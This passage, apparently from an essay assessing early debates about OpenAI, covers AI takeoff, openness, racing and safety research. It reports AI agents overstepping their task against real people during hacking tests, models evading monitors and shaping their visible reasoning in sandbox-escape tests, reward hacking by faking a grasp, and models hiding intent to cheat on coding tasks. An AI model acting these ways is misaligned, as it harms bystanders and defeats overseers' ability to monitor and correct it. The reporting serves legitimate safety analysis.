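Whether this becomes a takeoff depends on whether it compounds. Suppose each equal step of progress doubles the pace. If the first step takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, and the total stays under two years however many steps follow. But if each discovery is harder than the last by enough to cancel out the extra speed, the pace levels off. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating the compounding case leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration,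 though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that this ability isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Repeating METR's study in a year would help settle the question. If the pace has doubled again while computing power has grown no faster than before, those who expected gradual progress will have been right only about the first decade. If the pace is still about twice the old rate, Alexander's one-month scenario will look much less likely.

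The same research is also relevant to Sutskever's plan for OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AI, which required someone to notice in time. Anthropic has written thresholds for this purpose. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. About a week later, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Sutskever's plan was weaker than it sounded because it had neither written thresholds nor outside reviewers, and even a company with both can be unsure whether it has crossed a threshold.

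### Whether the danger was misuse or loss of control

Levy asked OpenAI's founders about a Dr. Evil using their technology, and Sutskever worried about someone unscrupulous building AI. Alexander was more afraid of an AI that nobody could control. Both problems have since appeared, though in much milder forms.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. On 2 December 2026, it wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that developers cannot yet guarantee that their AI systems will always behave as intended, and that "alignment is not solved".

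AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which researchers gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Other organizations had also seen agents do unintended things during tests.

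This is closer to Alexander's fear than to Levy's, since nobody at AISI intended harm. But AISI could pause its tests and change the rules, and Alexander was worried about an AI so capable that its makers couldn't do that. The incident also partly supports the argument of Salem, a Slate Star Codex commenter, that an AI can act only through the things people connect it to. The agents needed the internet, and restricting their access was part of the remedy. But people have good reasons to connect AI to the internet, which makes Salem's point less reassuring in practice.

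Developers often use one AI to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes out as it plans. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

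Those models were following instructions, so the results show what they can do but not what they would do without them. The results still support what Alexander told Daniel, the reader who hoped that open research on weak AIs would give early warning of problems, because a monitor that catches a model this year may miss its successor.

There is also new evidence about Dr. Evil, the person who would deliberately use AI to do harm. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model it planned to let anyone download. British and American government testers examined it, and The Decoder reported that its safeguards didn't stop it from following requests to help develop software exploits or carry out offensive hacking.

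Altman told Levy that many good AIs would restrain the bad ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the most recent leading models. Defenders who can use those models therefore have an advantage over an attacker who has to rely on Kimi K3. But they have this advantage partly because the strongest models are closed, which is the opposite of what Altman was recommending.

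So far, events have most resembled a case that Alexander discussed only briefly, in which AI improves slowly by his standards but the control problem is hard. Developers have had years to learn from weaker systems, but they still can't guarantee how the strong ones will behave. Publishing failures, as AISI did with its own, is useful in such a world.

A repeated contest could test how hard it is to control AI. One team would train a hidden goal into a strong model, and another would try to find and remove it without knowing what it was. If the second team kept succeeding as models improved, Alexander would look too pessimistic. If it succeeded less often over time, the founders' question about who should own AI would matter less than whether anyone could control it. Even a long run of successes would leave some doubt about whether people could control an AI cleverer than both teams.

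### How open OpenAI would be

Altman promised in 2015 that everyone would have all of OpenAI's work. A LessWrong commenter thought the promise would be easy to reverse, and was right. OpenAI's strongest models are closed, so customers can use them but can't download them.

OpenAI announced the change in stages. In its charter, published in April 2018, it told the public roughly what Sutskever had told his colleagues two years earlier, that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, because people might misuse it. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was something like the process Alexander had asked for, though GPT-2 was far weaker than the AI he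 feared.

By March 2023 OpenAI was disclosing much less. In its technical report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, its training data and the methods used to build it, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Alexander and Bostrom had given safety reasons for secrecy, but any company also has competitive reasons for it, and outsiders can't tell how much each influenced OpenAI's decision.

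OpenAI hasn't kept everything closed. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run and modify it. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights closed. In 2015 Karpathy described sharing as a default rather than an obligation. That has turned out to be more accurate than Altman's promise, although OpenAI no longer shares its best work by default.

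Other companies have shared more than OpenAI has. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both models are Chinese, so much of the wide distribution that OpenAI's founders wanted now comes from companies unconnected to them.

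AISI's gap is close to the few months' lead that Bostrom guessed a developer would have in a very open field, even though the leading American companies keep their best models closed. The two measures aren't quite the same, because Bostrom meant the lead over the next developer, open or closed, and AISI measured only hacking. But they suggest that a laboratory gains less time by keeping its work secret than Alexander hoped.

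A shorter gap in months may not mean that open models are catching up in ability. If the leading companies now progress twice as fast, four to seven months of their work equals eight to fourteen months at the old pace, which is more than the earlier gap. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic and isn't about hacking, so this calculation doesn't measure the gap in ability, but it is a reason for caution about the narrowing gap in months.

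Open-weight models haven't caused the catastrophe Alexander feared, but that is weak evidence against him, because he was worried about superhuman AI. The useful test will come when closed laboratories build something they consider too dangerous to offer without strong safeguards. Open models currently trail closed ones by about half a year, so if that gap holds, anyone might be able to download an equivalent about six months later and remove any safeguards it had. If defenders can reliably prepare in that time, open release is safer than he thought.

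### Whether OpenAI started a race or joined one

Hoffman argued that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous by catching up with it, while Alexander and some of Hoffman's readers thought the race was already under way.

Some later evidence supports the view that OpenAI joined a race. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the kind of neural network that ChatGPT and its main competitors use. By 2021 Google had also built a working chatbot, LaMDA. With both of these and far more money than OpenAI, Google did not need OpenAI to make it a serious competitor.

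But Google hadn't released LaMDA to the public as a general chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. That month Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Brundage and Hoffman had worried about this behavior. These events show that OpenAI made Google hurry its products, but not how much safety work Google skipped to do so.

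Some of OpenAI's own people also went on to found competitors. Dario Amodei left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Someone who counted OpenAI as one more laboratory in 2017 may therefore have counted too few. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with the same settings as before and every team's ability known, the chance of disaster rises from 72 percent with six teams to 78 percent with eight.

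Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in April 2023, partly to move faster. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended mergers, but not as a way to speed a team up.

Christiano thought an additional group with good intentions might improve coordination, and there has been some coordination since. OpenAI and DeepMind published safety research together in 2017. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum to work on safety standards. The companies kept competing to build stronger models despite both efforts.

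That competition now limits what the public can learn about the risks. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bostrom had seen value in both withholding such information and letting outsiders scrutinize AI, but Anthropic's redactions show that it is hard to do both.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not existed. Without it, Sutskever might have stayed at Google and persuaded it to move faster. Amodei might have started a company anyway, or another firm might have released a popular chatbot in 2023. OpenAI could therefore have brought the race forward by a few months or by several years, and the events that followed don't show which.

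Google's internal documents could narrow the range. If its plans from the summer of 2022 included releasing a chatbot the next year, ChatGPT probably changed the timing only a little. If Google meant to keep LaMDA private until it was much safer, OpenAI did a good deal of what Hoffman accused it of. Such documents might come out, since lawsuits have already made OpenAI's emails public. They would still reveal little about a founder's decision in 2015, when nobody knew that a chatbot would prompt Google to act.

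### Whether OpenAI would help with safety

Soares hoped that OpenAI would produce promising alignment research, while Hoffman and Constantin feared that it would distract people from more important safety work.

Soares fairly soon got what he hoped for. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI when nobody can write down exactly what they want. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behavior and picks the better one. A second program learns to score behavior in a way that predicts these choices, and the AI learns to get high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgments.

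With this method, an AI can learn to satisfy the person watching without doing the job, a weakness Alexander would have recognized. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The method also proved very valuable commercially. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT similarly, so a technique from alignment research helped make the product that alarmed Google. Soares had wanted alignment research in addition to capabilities research, and in this case the same work served as both.

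OpenAI has continued to publish on safety. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that an AI monitor was much better at catching another AI cheating on programming tasks when it could read that AI's written reasoning than when it saw only its actions. They also found that punishing the AI for thinking about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions and cheat anyway. These findings are useful to anyone building monitors, including OpenAI's competitors, and are harder to dismiss as capabilities research. They also help explain why AISI is worried about losing visible reasoning.

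The evidence against OpenAI comes largely from people who worked there. Amodei, Christiano and Schulman, the three people at OpenAI whose alignment work MIRI recommended in 2016, had all left by August 2024. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on how to control superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported the next year, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that much. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever and had helped write the 2017 paper, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Brundage left that October.

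The departures continued in 2026. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

People who resign in protest are more likely to speak up than those who are content, and some join competitors. But Leike and Robinson had been responsible for safety work, so they were well placed to know how the company treated it. They criticized the company's priorities rather than the quality of its research. OpenAI may well have published good alignment research and still given it too little time and computing power.

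Yoshua Bengio, whom OpenAI named as an adviser at its launch, urged safety-minded staff on 8 October 2026 to leave all the frontier laboratories, not only OpenAI. His advice goes against the hope, which Ladish and Open Philanthropy had shared in different forms, that people who cared about safety could do the most good by influencing a leading laboratory from inside. Staff who follow it will stop helping to build AI they consider dangerous, but fewer people inside will argue for caution or be able to warn the public.

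OpenAI could settle part of the argument by letting an independent auditor publish how much of its computing power and staff time goes to alignment each year. That would show whether Leike's complaint still holds. Deciding how to count work like the 2022 paper would be harder, because it made a model more obedient and also helped the company compete.
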